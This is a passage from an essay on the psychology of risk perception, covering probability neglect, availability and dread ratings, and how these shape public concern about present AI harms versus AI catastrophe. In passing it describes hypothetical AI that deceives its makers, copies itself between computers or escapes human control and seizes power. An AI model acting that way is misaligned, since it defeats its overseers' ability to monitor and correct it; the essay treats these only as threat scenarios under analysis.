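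*Valuing Money and Things* offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve fear. People can easily combine a sum of money with a probability because it is already a number, but they can't do this with a side effect such as insomnia. Philips and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but they cite an experiment in which the shift remained when researchers printed each person's price beside the side effect. If this explanation is partly right, it also applies to AI risks, because wrongful arrest and human extinction aren't measured in money either.

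Studies of other unpleasant experiences have produced conflicting results. In *Money does not stink*, participants were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with bad smells than when they gambled with the sums they would have paid to avoid them. But *A shocking experiment* (2007), which used real shocks, found that people distorted probabilities about as much as others had in studies of losing money. This weakens the case for relying heavily on the 2001 study, in which the shock was imaginary. It is fairly likely that emotional outcomes make people less sensitive to probability, but unlikely that most frightened people ignore it completely. Nobody has tested the effect with an outcome remotely as bad as a catastrophe.

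### Neglect, overweighting and rounding to zero

People can distort probabilities without being frightened. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this a central part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. In 1992 they described the distortion with a formula:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it gets in a decision. If g equals 1, the two are the same. For losses of money, Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.69, which gives these weights:

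| Stated probability | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 95% |

People who follow this curve overweight small chances and underweight large ones, even when they know the odds. A woman may know that her chance of losing a suitcase is 1% and still buy insurance that would be worth its price only if the chance were 4%.

Overweighting differs from probability neglect in how a person reacts when the odds change. Going by the table, someone who overweights a 1% chance will still pay about four times as much to avoid a 10% chance, while someone who neglects probability will pay nearly the same for both. In the shock experiment, the implied weights were 35% for a 1% chance and 50% for a 99% chance, so the curve was almost flat between impossibility and certainty. *Feeling the numbers* (2014) describes neglect as a matter of degree,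 with the usual distortion growing stronger for emotional outcomes, such as a romantic dinner, than for unemotional ones, such as an electricity bill.

Treating a small chance as zero is the opposite error to overweighting it. Sunstein cites a study in which researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, those odds add up to a 1% chance of death. He also describes experiments in which people would pay little or nothing to insure against a risk below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss for a risk above it. The formula cannot produce this behaviour, because it gives a one-in-a-million chance about 72 times its proper weight, while many people give it none. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to gambles with odds of 1% or more, so there is no reason to trust it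 for much smaller odds.

Rounding a tiny risk to zero can be sensible for one person, who faces thousands of such risks and has limited time to think about them, but it is a worse policy for a government. Sunstein gives the example of a 1 in 500,000 risk, which a single citizen can reasonably ignore but which would kill 400 people in a population of 200 million. The same odds of a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would mean an expected 16,000 deaths. Each person's risk would be the same in both cases, so personal experience of small risks is a poor guide to how seriously society should take the risk of such a disaster.

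### Odds that people learn from experience

In the experiments described so far, participants read the probability. Outside the laboratory, people mostly learn how risky something is by doing it, and they then tend to underweight rare events. Psychologists call this difference in weighting the description-experience gap. To study it, they tell one group the odds of two gambles and let another group learn about the gambles by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes. Both groups then choose between the gambles.

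Part of the gap comes from small samples. If a button causes a loss 1% of the time, 82% of people who press it 20 times will never see the loss, so they have no reason to suspect it exists. The other 18% will see it at least once in 20 presses, and may conclude that it is five times as common as it is. Recent outcomes also tend to influence people more, so a loss that happened long ago counts for less.

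Several years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that the danger from AI is negligible, though many people who have used AI daily over that time may feel that they show it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe had been 1% in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared. The chance of getting through all four without one would have been 96%, compared with 100% if there had been no danger at all, so the quiet years barely help to tell the two cases apart.

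The gap also affects rare present harms. Facial recognition software has scanned many people who noticed no consequences, and they conclude from experience that the technology is harmless. Someone wrongly jailed because of it concludes the opposite from a single case. Neither can work out the rate of wrongful arrests from their own experience, but the first group is far larger and includes most voters.

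### Combining the two distortions

An example with hypothetical numbers shows how distorted probabilities interact with scope insensitivity. Suppose one danger is certain to harm 10,000 people, and another has a 1% chance of harming all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of people harmed is 10,000 for the first danger and 80 million for the second, which is 8,000 times as many.

Now replace the 1% with its weight of about 4%, and replace each number of people N with N^a, the power function for concern about lives. If a is 0.5, the certain harm scores 100. The possible catastrophe scores about 89,400 multiplied by 4%, or roughly 3,600. The ratio has fallen from 8,000 to 1 to about 36 to 1. If a is 0.1, the order reverses and the certain harm arouses about six times as much concern. The two are equal when

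0.04 × 800,000^a = 1

which gives a value for a of about 0.24. The exponents that fitted people's payments for wildlife, wilderness and safety ranged from 0.02 to 0.23, and all of them would put the certain harm first. The exponent of 0.32 that fitted judgements about wars would put the catastrophe first, by about 3 to 1.

The next table shows the ratio of concern about the catastrophe to concern about the certain harm, for different ways of treating the 1% chance. A ratio below 1 means the certain harm causes more concern.

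| Weight given to the 1% chance | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as stated | 8,000 | 9 | 0.04 |
| 4%, from the weighting formula | 32,000 | 36 | 0.16 |
| 35%, as in the shock experiment | 280,000 | 313 | 1.4 |
| 0, after rounding down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overweighting by itself makes people more concerned about the catastrophe than expected loss would justify. Scope insensitivity reduces that concern and has a much larger effect here. Using the most fearful weight instead of the stated probability multiplies concern by 35, while lowering a from 1 to 0.1 divides it by about 200,000. Only rounding the probability to zero can eliminate the concern entirely, however many people are at stake.

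Applying these functions to lives is only an illustration, because Tversky and Kahneman studied gambles with modest sums of money. Nobody knows whether their curve holds for deaths, or whether people multiply the resulting weight by the size of a disaster. Still, the example shows that a person could accept all the stated figures and put either danger first.

### Which way small chances push concern about AI

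Fear can make people less sensitive to the difference between a low forecast and a high one. The weighting formula turns chances of 0.1% and 10% into weights of 0.8% and 17%, so a hundredfold difference becomes about twentyfold. If a vivid story about AI reduced sensitivity as much as the imagined shock did, the two chances would feel almost the same, and a frightened reader might support the same measures in either case.

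Conflicting forecasts may add to the alarm. Sunstein describes an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi in which participants received one estimate of a risk from industry and another from the government. They gave more weight to the higher estimate, regardless of its source. Experts' published odds of an AI catastrophe also conflict, and if people treat them the same way, the most pessimistic forecasters will have disproportionate influence.

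People who feel no fear may instead underweight a small chance. Having never experienced an AI catastrophe, they may treat a stated 1% chance as zero. Sunstein observes that a risk can come "on-screen" suddenly. If so, public concern about AI could jump after a dramatic warning even if people had learned little about the odds.

Sunstein notes that people care far more about cutting a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, though both cuts prevent the same expected loss. By the weighting formula, the first cut is worth about two and a half times as much as the second. Advocates focused on catastrophe can usually offer only the second kind, since no known safety technique would eliminate the danger. Advocates focused on present harms have a similar difficulty when they propose to make wrongful arrests or voice-cloning fraud less common. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) add in *Dreadful Possibilities,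 Neglected Probabilities* that people who neglect probability will also do too little about likely harms, because they assume these harms will happen anyway.

All of this assumes that people had a probability they could use. Sunstein makes an exception for dangers to which nobody can assign one. He writes that people might do well to concentrate on the worst case in such situations, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Some catastrophe-focused advocates could use this exception to answer a charge of probability neglect. But maximin would justify the same effort against a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as against a one-in-ten chance, and advocates who rely on it give up any claim that the danger is likely. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that strict Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reject the exception. These Bayesians think a person who lacks good evidence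 should still settle on a number and act on it.

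## Studies of memory, news and imagination: availability

People usually have to estimate the probability of an AI harm themselves. Nobody tells a job applicant the odds that a screening program will treat her unfairly, and experts disagree about the odds of extinction. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often use the availability heuristic, which means estimating from examples they remember or imagine. Someone might estimate a town's divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances, or a politician's chance of defeat by thinking of ways she could lose votes. People can remember examples of present AI harms, but they can only imagine an AI catastrophe.

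### Ease of recall as a guide to frequency

The shortcut often works because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. People can also sense how much they could recall before they try. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 participants categories such as flowers or Russian novelists. For some categories, participants had seven seconds to estimate how many examples they could name in two minutes. For others, they spent two minutes naming examples. Across 16 categories, the average estimate and the average number named had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

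Errors arise when something other than frequency makes examples easy to find. In the best-known experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. It is easier to search memory for words that start with R, like "road", than for words with R in third place, like "word". All five letters are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of them. The median estimate was that a letter appears first twice as often as third.

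One weakness of this result is that Tversky and Kahneman chose their letters from the eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first, while most consonants are more common in first. Someone who assumed that consonants usually come first would have made the same mistakes without trying to recall any words.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem. Participants saw two grids of crosses, a wide one with three rows of eight and a tall one with nine rows of two, and estimated how many paths led from top to bottom through one cross in each row. Both grids have 512 paths (8³ = 2⁹ = 512). But 46 of 54 people saw more paths in the wide grid, where the paths are short and easy to picture. The median estimates were 40 paths for the wide grid and 18 for the tall one, both far below the true number.

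Neither experiment shows whether people go by the number of examples they find or by how easy it feels to find them, because the two normally go together. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated them in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991). They asked some participants to describe six occasions on which they had behaved assertively and others to describe twelve, which is harder. Those who described twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, although they had twice as much evidence. When the researchers told participants that background music affected recall, which gave them another explanation for how easy or hard the task felt, the participants stopped relying on that feeling.

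By the same reasoning, asking someone for two ways AI has hurt people might raise her concern more than asking for twelve. Someone who struggles to list ten routes to extinction might feel reassured. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction. If both are right, a long list of dangers may be less persuasive than a short one when readers have to think of the dangers themselves.

### Causes of death in memory and in newspapers

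In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans die from various causes. Yudkowsky summarises the results in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. People knew roughly which causes kill many and which kill few, but they greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer, when it killed fewer than either.

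Part of this pattern can be explained by the fact that people who are unsure of a set of numbers tend to guess towards the middle, so they overestimate the small ones and underestimate the big ones. But this tendency would not lead them to rank homicide above diabetes. To do that, they must have had some reason to think of murders more readily than of deaths from diabetes.

In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted the deaths reported in two American newspapers to see whether press coverage could explain people's errors in estimating how common different causes of death are. The newspapers gave far more space to violent deaths than to illness, and people's errors followed the same pattern. Yudkowsky gives the correlations between the errors and selective reporting as 0.85 and 0.89, which are very high for this kind of research.

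Those correlations do not show that the newspapers caused the errors. Editors may print murders because readers already find them gripping. Or murder may be memorable to editors and readers alike because it is sudden and somebody is to blame. People also hear about deaths from friends and from television drama. Combs and Slovic did not run an experiment that could separate these explanations. Years of selective news probably have some effect on people with few other sources of information, but the correlations don't show how large the effect is.

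### Floods that nobody remembers

People who rely on memory will tend to underestimate anything that has not happened yet. Yudkowsky notes, for example, that people refuse to buy flood insurance even when government subsidies bring its price far below the average loss it covers. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains, suggested in 1962 that they could not imagine a flood that had never occurred, and called them "prisoners of their experience". They seemed not to think it worth planning for a loss larger than that from the worst flood they remembered.

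Protection against small floods can make this worse. Yudkowsky cites 1978 research that found dams and levees made floods rarer, but people then took fewer precautions and average yearly damage rose. Suppose a town used to flood every 5 years at a cost of $10 million, or $2 million a year on average. After the town builds a dam, floods come only once in 50 years, so residents feel safe most of the time, and developers put houses on the dry land by the river. Each flood now costs $200 million, which doubles the average to $4 million a year.

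Something similar could happen with AI. Developers fix the failures that users meet every day, which leaves users with fewer reminders that AI systems fail. The failures people do remember, such as a wrongful arrest or an invented legal citation, may also come to seem like the worst that AI can do. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to human extinction and thinks people may underestimate its risk. One possible near miss he mentions is the eruption of the Toba volcano about 75,000 years ago. Some researchers think it left only a few thousand people alive, though others doubt it was so deadly. Either way, nobody remembers it, because it happened long before the invention of writing.

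Yudkowsky is a prominent catastrophe-focused advocate, and this argument helps his side. He is right that having no memory of human extinction is a poor reason for calm, since no living person could have one. But the lack of a memory doesn't show that people underestimate the risk, just as having no memory of an invasion from Mars doesn't show that they underestimate the chance of one.

Relying on memory should lead people to give present AI harms more weight overall, since these are the only AI harms anyone can remember. The effect will be weaker for harms such as investment fraud, whose victims may not realise that AI was involved.

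### Picturing an outcome

People can imagine events they have no memory of, and picturing an event can make it seem more likely. Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did, even though imagining the result had given them no new information about the voters.

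The effect reverses when the outcome is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman and colleagues told students that an illness, which the researchers had made up, was spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Students who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

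Asking people to imagine an AI catastrophe may not always help the advocates who warn of one. An army of robots is easy to picture, but few of these advocates expect one. The loss of control they describe involves software that deceives its makers and copies itself between computers. That may be harder to imagine, as an inflamed liver is harder to imagine than a headache, and sceptics who try could even become more sceptical. A biological attack that a criminal planned with a chatbot's help is probably easier to imagine, because people have lived through a pandemic.

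Films might make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine, and many critics say that fear of AI comes from science fiction. Direct evidence is scarce. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, came close to testing the claim with a survey of Americans about autonomous weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons, and among heavy viewers the link was stronger when the researchers reminded them of popular culture first. The researchers varied the reminder experimentally but did not control which films people had watched, and people who seek out such films may differ in other ways. The study makes it plausible that films affect what people think about military AI, but opposing a weapon is different from expecting extinction, so it remains open whether films raise anyone's estimate of the chance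 of a catastrophe.

Details make a scenario easier to imagine, but every added detail makes it less probable. Yudkowsky describes an experiment at a congress of professional forecasters in the early 1980s. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second scenario includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the second group gave significantly higher probabilities. Psychologists usually attribute this error to judging a story by how typical it seems, which is a different shortcut from availability, though the invasion also gives forecasters a reason for the break that they might not have thought of.

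Suppose a story about AI has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. Every step sounds convincing, but the whole story has only a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of coming true. People tend to overestimate the probability of such chains, so a detailed account of an AI takeover may persuade them more than it should.

People also tend to make the opposite mistake, underestimating the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If a disaster could happen in any of seven independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%, but people tend to guess lower. The participants who saw 18 paths in a grid with 512 made a similar error. Yudkowsky points out that extinction is this kind of event, because it could happen in several ways, including some that nobody has foreseen. He adds that detailed reassurance can mislead as much as detailed alarm,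 for instance when someone calls a technology safe because five separate safeguards will all work.

### How much AI news concerns extinction

People who complain that talk of doom crowds out present harms are partly making a claim about news coverage, which researchers can check by counting. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted the negative effects of AI mentioned in news articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched an international news database for 41 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", kept only national outlets, and could download 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to list every negative effect of AI that each article mentioned. It found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 of the articles.

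Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 1,060 of these effects by hand. Existential risks, which include human extinction and loss of control over AI, made up 3.6%. Economic risks such as job loss made up 13.2%, and deception and manipulation 9.4%. GPT-4o sorted the rest into broader groups, and the researchers calculated what share of the 16,312 articles mentioned each group at least once:

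| Type of risk | Share of articles that mention a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, politics) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse, violent or sexual material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The share for existential risk is higher here than in the hand-sorted sample because an article mentions about three negative effects on average, and existential risk need only be one of them. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded, including those that mentioned no negative effects.

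When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own, they found that it had caught 95% of the existential risks, but that a quarter of the effects it labelled existential belonged in other categories. If it made errors at the same rate across all the articles, the true share would be closer to 6% than 7%. The researchers' published instructions also mistakenly describe the existential category as unequal access to AI, which is the description of another category. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name, since it could hardly have caught so many existential risks using that description.

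These figures are strong evidence against the claim that doom dominated the news in those years. Seven times as many articles mentioned societal risks as existential ones. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often (9.1%) than left-leaning ones (6.8%), but it was a minor theme in both.

However, the categories do not exactly match the division between present harms and catastrophe. Allaham and colleagues put chemical and biological weapons under content safety, although these weapons could cause mass death. Their societal category includes jobs that might be lost to AI as well as jobs already lost to it. Their sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls, news in other languages and everything published since October 2024, including the warnings of September 2026.

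A count of articles is an imperfect measure of what people remember, because it gives a front-page interview about extinction the same weight as a short item about a chatbot's privacy settings. Murders were a small share of deaths but a large part of what readers remembered. Extinction could likewise be a large part of what people recall about AI even if it is the subject of only a small share of articles. Testing this would require asking readers what they remember.

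### How a fear can feed on itself

News coverage and public opinion also affect each other. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007; first published in 1999) describes how this can turn a minor worry into a national one. An availability cascade usually starts with a striking event. A few people say in public that it reveals a serious danger. Others who know little about the subject reasonably assume that these people have grounds for concern, and come to believe it too. As more people talk about the danger, examples of it come to mind more easily, which makes it seem even more likely.

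Reputation adds to the pressure, because some people who have doubts keep quiet or say they agree to avoid looking callous or stupid. This removes contrary evidence from public discussion, so the next person to consider the question hears only from people who seem alarmed. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who understand this process and try to start it. Many of them sincerely believe in the danger, partly because they spend their time with others who do.

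One of their cases concerns Alar, a chemical that American farmers sprayed on apples. In early 1989 its manufacturer was halfway through a rodent study, in which moderate amounts of Alar had not caused tumours but high doses of one of its components had. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, extrapolated from these results that about 1 in every 4,200 young children exposed to Alar would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned for people to hear its message repeatedly, from many outlets, within a short time. Celebrities joined the campaign, and officials who wanted to wait for more research risked seeming indifferent to children with cancer.

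The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the evidence and put the risk at 1 in 111,000, but by then shops and schools had removed apples. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States later that year. The agency eventually lowered its estimate to 1 in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the figure first publicized.

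Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in their notes that some scientists still defended the case against Alar, and that they are using vivid stories to convince readers that vivid stories are powerful. They also selected cases in which they thought the public had overreacted, so their examples can't show how often cascades mislead people.

Cascades can also spread concern about real problems that people had ignored. Kuran and Sunstein give the struggle for black civil rights as one example. So even if concern about AI catastrophe or biased algorithms spread through a cascade, that would not show that the concern was mistaken.

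An availability cascade would be hard to prove, because one would have to show that people were reacting to one another. If millions of people read the same warning and each becomes worried independently, Kuran and Sunstein would not call it a cascade. They also describe local cascades, which stay within one group of people who mostly talk among themselves. AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom engage with each other's work, so each field could develop its own local cascade, and its members would find their own field's examples the easiest to recall.

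Silence about a danger can also reinforce itself, because the danger seems smaller when nobody mentions it. An engineer who privately worries about extinction may say nothing because she expects her colleagues to laugh, and each of them may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A manager who suspects that his company's hiring software is biased may notice that nobody else has complained and conclude that he is wrong.

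### Terrorism and climate change

In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), Sunstein later used availability to help explain why the United States had responded so forcefully to terrorism and done so little about climate change. He pointed out that the Iraq war had already cost the country more than it would have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans could picture a terrorist attack, but climate change had no event that they could picture so clearly.

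Availability was only part of his explanation. The attacks provoked outrage because they had culprits, and Americans expected that fighting terrorism would protect them soon. They expected action on climate change to be expensive and to bring them little benefit in the near future. Because the two dangers differ in so many ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of availability.

AI catastrophe resembles climate change in that the worst is still to come and people don't associate it with any single event. However, people can imagine a hostile machine as a culprit, as they can a terrorist. Present harms have real victims, but there has been no day when everybody saw the same harm. Sunstein thought that Americans would support costly action on climate change if striking incidents persuaded them that they would soon benefit greatly from it. An AI disaster that killed thousands of people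 might similarly increase support for costly action on AI, whether or not it was good evidence about the chance of extinction.

Even a danger that everyone can picture may not change what people do. Kuran and Sunstein note that reports about the risks of driving and X-rays have had little effect on behaviour, because people see at once what they would lose by giving them up. The American media were full of warnings about AIDS in the 1980s, but many people at high risk continued to have unprotected sex. More than a billion people now use AI, and they too may be slow to act on a danger, present or future, if that means giving up something they use every day.

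## Rating studies: dread, unfamiliarity and where AI falls

Cars kill far more people than nuclear power does, but many people find nuclear power more frightening. News coverage may explain part of this. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues looked for another explanation in the qualities of the dangers. They asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, to rate 30 activities and technologies. Psychologists call this the psychometric method, and some have since used it to study AI.

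### From nine ratings to two factors

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans whom they recruited online. Some participants ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64, motor vehicles 50 and vaccinations 20. All the participants then rated every item on nine seven-point scales, which asked:

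- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed to the risk know it
- how precisely science knows it
- how far skill or care can protect someone
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction"
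- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people often dread hazards that they think could kill large numbers at once. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that groups correlated ratings and replaces each group with a single score, called a factor. It reduced the nine ratings from 1978 to two factors. Dread combined mass death, certain death and gut-level fear. Unfamiliarity, which psychologists usually call "unknown risk", combined newness, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor knowledge among both scientists and the people exposed. In later studies, dread also included lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits, and unfamiliarity also included effects that nobody can observe.

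Fox-Glassman and Weber found two similar factors 35 years after the original study. Dread had become more influential, with involuntariness and lack of control contributing more to it than before. A quality can therefore move from one factor towards the other, so the factors summarise a particular set of answers and are not fixed features of the mind.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic mapped 81 hazards by dread and unfamiliarity. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. Cars scored well below it on both because they are familiar and usually kill one person or a few people at a time. Slovic found that the public saw more risk in hazards that scored higher on dread and wanted them regulated more strictly, while unfamiliarity mattered much less.

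Experts' judgements of risk followed the number of deaths more closely. But when experts, students and members of two civic groups rated the qualities of the 30 items on the nine scales, all four groups gave similar answers, and they placed nuclear power at or near the worst end on the undesirable qualities. The experts agreed that nuclear power was dreaded but gave this less weight when they judged how risky it was.

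### Small accidents as warnings

Slovic argued that people treat an accident with a dreaded, unfamiliar technology as a signal of worse to come. They learn little about trains from a crash that kills many passengers, but a minor accident at a nuclear reactor may lead them to think that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of Slovic's essays, recounts his example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation, more public opposition and less use of reactors worldwide, at enormous cost to the industry.

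Such a reaction can be reasonable, because an accident is evidence about how often accidents happen. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a new technology will average one serious accident every 1,000 years and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will average one every 50 years. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to about 69%, and the expected number of accidents per year rises almost fivefold. One more car crash would barely change anyone's estimate, because there have already been millions.

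By this reasoning, if an AI system copied itself to another computer during a test, the incident could deserve more attention than its damage alone would justify, even if there was none. One biased hiring tool can also be a signal of wider harm, since other employers may use the same software. But people may be slower to notice that signal, because they dread a rejection letter much less than a reactor accident. Slovic's idea explains why the public reacts strongly to some small incidents, but judging how much a given incident reveals requires separate evidence.

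### Generative AI among seven digital hazards

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to score the overall risk of seven digital hazards on a scale of 1 to 7, then rate each hazard on nine qualities much like those used in 1978. The researchers averaged five of these ratings into a dread score and four into an unfamiliarity score.

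| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar of the seven hazards, even among the participants who rated their own knowledge of cybersecurity highest. Carbone and colleagues place it among the hazards with high dread, but its dread score was only a little above the midpoint of 4 and below the scores for malware and both kinds of theft. Its overall risk score was the second lowest. People who dreaded AI more tended to think it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the hazards. Unfamiliarity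 was almost uncorrelated with how risky they thought AI was (−0.05), which fits Slovic's earlier finding that dread matters more than unfamiliarity.

The questionnaire's wording limits what these scores can show about AI harms. Malware and phishing are attacks, whereas the questionnaire described generative AI as software that creates text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example. Internet browsing is a fairer comparison because people also do it for its benefits, and AI scored higher than browsing on all three measures. Participants who had ChatGPT in mind were rating an everyday tool, so their moderate dread does not show how much they would dread a criminal's use of a cloned voice or an AI that escaped human control.

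### Extinction and everyday harms on the same scales

The German study *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing the two concerns. It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "destroys humanity" or "carries out medical diagnoses". Each participant rated a random 15 of these for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

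On average, the experts thought the developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5). But their answers varied more from one statement to another. The following ratings include one statement about extinction, one about loss of control and four about harms closer to those already occurring:

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
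|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 55.2 | 24.5 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 66.7 | 13.0 | 62.3 | 38.2 |
| destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.7 |

Both groups rated criminal misuse and AI hiring decisions as bigger personal risks than the destruction of humanity. They may have been considering both how bad each development would be and how likely it was, which is a sensible way to judge risk. The experts in particular thought extinction very unlikely within ten years.

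The ratings of overall value are harder to interpret. Participants were told to assume that each development had come true, yet the public rated the destruction of humanity (−43.4) slightly less negatively than AI hiring decisions (−45.5) and much less negatively than criminal misuse (−66.1). Some participants probably ignored the instruction or did not take the statement about humanity's destruction seriously. The typical member of the public finished in 9.8 minutes, which allows less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick emotional reactions more than careful thought.

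*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same public survey, reported that perceived risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the differences in value between the statements, and that likelihood added nothing significant. This result does not show probability neglect, because someone who has been told to assume that an event has happened is right to disregard its probability.

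The 2025 comparison also estimated that perceived benefit influenced overall value about three times as much as perceived risk did among experts, and about twice as much among the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily, but that conclusion depends on comparing people with one another. When the researchers compared the 71 statements instead, the weights on risk were almost equal (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), and the main difference was that experts gave benefits somewhat more weight.

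The expert ratings are also less certain than the table suggests. Each participant saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. Of the 119 experts, 62 described their knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed rather than expert.

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The link was weaker among the experts (−0.30). The affect heuristic could explain the link, since people who feel good about AI may judge it both useful and safe. Sunstein describes experiments by Slovic and colleagues in which information about a technology's benefits changed people's view of its risks. If people judge AI this way, enjoying a chatbot could reduce their concern about both discrimination and extinction.

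### Three AI dangers, quality by quality

The German participants rated extinction and everyday harms on the same scales, but those scales did not include dread or unfamiliarity. The next table therefore applies Slovic's qualities to three dangers: a rogue AI that seizes power, a hiring tool biased against some applicants, and fraud using a deepfake (a faked voice, image or video). The entries are inferences from how each danger works, not survey results.

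| Quality | Rogue AI | Biased hiring tool | Deepfake fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dread* | | | |
| Uncontrollable | Yes, once it has escaped | Mostly, for the applicant | Partly, since a victim can hang up and call back |
| Involuntary | Yes | Mostly, as the employer chooses the tool | Yes |
| Fatal | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Kills many at once | Yes | No | No |
| Gut-level fear | Strong if a person believes it possible | Weak | Strong during the call |
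| Unfair split of risk and benefit | Yes, if developers profit while everyone bears the risk | Yes | Yes |
| *Unfamiliarity* | | | |
| New | Yes | A new tool for an old wrong | A new tool for an old crime |
| Delayed | Yes | No, though discovery may take years | No |
| Hard to observe | Yes, if the AI deceives people | Yes | Yes, until the money has gone |
| Poorly understood | Yes, and experts disagree | By applicants more than by researchers | By victims more than by researchers |

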